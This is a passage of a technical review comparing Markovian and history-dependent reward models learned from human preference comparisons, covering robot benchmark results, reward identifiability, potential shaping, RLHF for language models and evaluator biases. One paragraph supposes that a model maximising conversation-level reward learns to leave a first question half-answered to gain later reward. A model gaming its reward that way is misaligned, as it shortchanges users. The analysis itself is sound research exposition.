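For hopping and walking, one of the four data sets accounts for about 86% of the Preference Transformer's gain over the Markovian model. The Markovian model scored 11.6 on that data set and the Preference Transformer scored 84.5. On the other three, they averaged 79.4 and 83.5, respectively.

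A backflip demonstration is more convincing. After 300 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to turn over twice in each jump, while an agent with a Markovian reward model did not. The evaluator's judgement depends on the number of rotations so far, which can't be determined from the robot's current position and speed.

The agents in the table chose actions using only the current state, even when their reward depended on history. Kim and colleagues also tried giving the agents the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. The average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on hopping and walking. They think this happened because the training algorithm's settings had been tuned for Markovian problems. The previous reward is also only one number, so it summarizes the history poorly.

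### Later comparisons

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics. It tested three training algorithms on three groups of tasks, and a transformer similar to Kim and colleagues' had a higher average than a Markovian model in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the walking tasks with the training algorithm that Kim and colleagues used. With that algorithm, the two models scored about the same on the four AntMaze data sets from the table, at 51.7 for the Markovian model and 51.1 for the transformer. The 29-point gap therefore disappeared when other people supplied the labels, though the bug affects both results.

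Results on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark favour the Markovian model. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that existing methods, including the Preference Transformer, rarely beat it. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained with the Markovian model succeeded 50% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the Preference Transformer. The second paper took its Preference Transformer results from the first, so the two comparisons are not independent.

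A program generated the Meta-World labels from a Markovian reward, so they contained no history dependence for the history-dependent model to learn. It had to learn from 500 or 1,000 comparisons that the past was irrelevant. One advantage of these data sets is that agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. On some other fixed data sets they can, so a high score there is weak evidence of a good reward model.

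History-dependent models look better again with crowd workers' labels on walking and maze tasks. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined four history-dependent reward models and got the best average in each group of tasks, although no method was best on every task. Markovian models did worse on walking data of mixed quality. Yuan and colleagues explain that a burst of speed can look good on its own but lead to a fall.

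These results fit the view that human judgements depend somewhat on history, and that a flexible model uses data inefficiently when they don't. But the studies with human labels mostly used different tasks from those with programmed labels, so the tasks could also explain the difference. Agents are also scored by the benchmarks' built-in rewards, so capturing a preference that those rewards omit doesn't raise the score.

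Predicting new human choices is a more direct test. *CHOP* (2026) trained a reward on whole trajectories of robots avoiding obstacles, and the reward matched people's choices on 83% of held-out comparisons. Larger networks did no better than a small one. Running a Markovian model on the same comparisons would measure how much of that accuracy depends on history.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

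People may depart from the standard model without caring about history. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative proposed by Knox and others in 2022, in which people judge how good each decision was. They add up Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the value lost by taking action a instead of the best one. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, this sum equals

R(σ) + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

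Suppose each step towards or away from a goal has a reward of −1. A segment of three steps towards the goal and a segment of three steps away both have a total reward of −3, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 choice. The alternative model scores the first segment 0 and the second −6, so it predicts that people will nearly always prefer the first.

The extra terms are potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. They cancel when the two segments share a start state and an end state, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the two models then agree. The alternative is still a sum of terms that each depend on one state and action, so a Markovian model can fit it perfectly, but the observer would be wrong to interpret the fitted numbers as the person's rewards.

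### Language models

An evaluator comparing a language model's outputs usually sees one prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fitting the same logistic model to these choices, with a score R(x, y) for each complete response y.

If the state is all the text so far, any score that depends only on that text is Markovian, so there is no need to drop the assumption.

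Reinforcement learning may also need a reward for each token (a word or part of a word), but comparisons of complete responses don't determine those rewards. Potential shaping can divide a response's score among its tokens in many ways without changing the total. The tokens in a three-token response with a score of 3 could receive 0, 0 and 3; 1, 1 and 1; or 5, −4 and 2. The choice may affect how fast the model learns, and a token's reward needn't reflect how much anybody liked that token.

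The scores themselves are also partly undetermined. Suppose R and R′ predict the same choices between all pairs of responses to prompt x. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the differences must match:

R′(x, y₁) − R′(x, y₂) = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)

Rearranging shows that R′(x, y) − R(x, y) is the same for every response y, so it is a function c(x) of the prompt alone. Conversely, adding any c(x) to the scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This is an instance of the general point in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that preferences identify rewards only through differences in return.

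The constant affects comparisons between prompts, but not which response to a given prompt is best. A higher average score on medical questions than on legal ones therefore doesn't mean that the medical answers are better.

In a conversation, the constant can also change what the model learns to do, because the model's replies influence the next prompt. Suppose one reply is worth 2 and ends the conversation. Another is worth 1 and leads to a follow-up question, whose best answer is worth 0.5. The first reply gives the higher total, 2 rather than 1.5. Adding 1 to the score of every answer to the follow-up question leaves all the comparisons unchanged but raises the second total to 2.5. A model trained to maximise the total over a conversation would then learn to leave the first question half-answered. Asking people to compare whole conversations would remove this ambiguity.

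### Context outside the text

The Markov assumption becomes a real restriction again if the reward model's input omits something that affects the person's judgement. For example, a user's "yes" can't be interpreted without the earlier messages, and even the whole conversation leaves out what happened before it began.

Suppose users who read a full explanation yesterday prefer a short answer today 88% of the time, while newcomers prefer a long answer 88% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of comparisons from each group and the text doesn't distinguish the groups, the short answer wins half the comparisons. The reward model then assigns both answers the same reward, although every user has a clear preference. A more flexible network can't fix this, because its input doesn't show who read the explanation.

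Differences between evaluators cause the same difficulty. Yuan and colleagues designed their mixture of reward models for evaluators who disagree, but the weights on the four models depend only on the clip. The mixture therefore makes the same prediction for a pair of clips whoever is judging.

### Preferences or biases?

A history-dependent reward model can represent more preferences than a Markovian one, but it can also represent more of people's mistakes in judgment. One example is the peak–end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last one. Suppose one clip has steps worth 3, 3 and 3, and another has steps worth 0, 0 and 8. A person who adds up the steps prefers the first clip, 9 to 8, while a person who averages the best and last steps prefers the second, 8 to 3. A history-dependent model can learn the second person's rule, and an agent trained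 on it may neglect everything except a strong finish.

Early and colleagues mention this rule as a reason to model history but don't test it. They leave open whether an agent should satisfy biased judgements or correct for them, but argue that the model must include the bias either way.

A Markovian model can't represent a rule about the last moment of a clip. If clips begin and end at random points, each state is about as likely to come last as first, so much of the rule's effect averages out. This is an advantage of the restriction, but the same averaging removes genuine preferences about order, such as collecting the key before entering the treasure zone. It also doesn't correct biases towards features of a single step, such as a showy movement.

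The choices alone may not show whether a pattern is a preference or a bias, but changing how the clips are cut can help. If people are influenced by whatever they see last, ending the clips at a different point will shift that influence to whatever now comes last. If they prefer that the key is collected first, they will still favor clips that show this.

Kim and colleagues offer another possible way to separate the two. They use the weights wₜ to predict human choices but leave them out when training the agent. If the weights capture the influence of memorable moments, the agent isn't trained on that influence. Nothing ensures that they do, however, and the model could instead assign a higher reward to a memorable moment.

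The evidence that flexible models can fit noise is clearer. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* trained a network to predict choices from whole segments and found that its predictions could change sharply between two almost identical segments of the same trajectory. Penalizing such changes reduced the problem. A sum of Markovian rewards is less prone to it because shifting the segment by one step only removes one reward and adds another.

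In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reversing 40% of the labels reduced the Preference Transformer's average score on six tasks from 77 to 61. The paper's own method also uses the history, but it scores behaviour by its similarity to the preferred clips as a group instead of fitting each comparison. Its average fell only from 78 to 71. Robustness therefore depends on the training method as well as on whether the model uses history. On Early and colleagues' tasks, where history did matter, their best model usually outperformed a Markovian model trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong.

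These experiments used random errors, which tend to cancel out as the data grow. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out, and a flexible model would learn it more accurately with more data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to bring people's judgements closer to the preference model, for instance by training the evaluators or changing the question. This could reduce biases, but evaluators who learn to add up separate steps might also stop reporting real preferences about the order of those steps.
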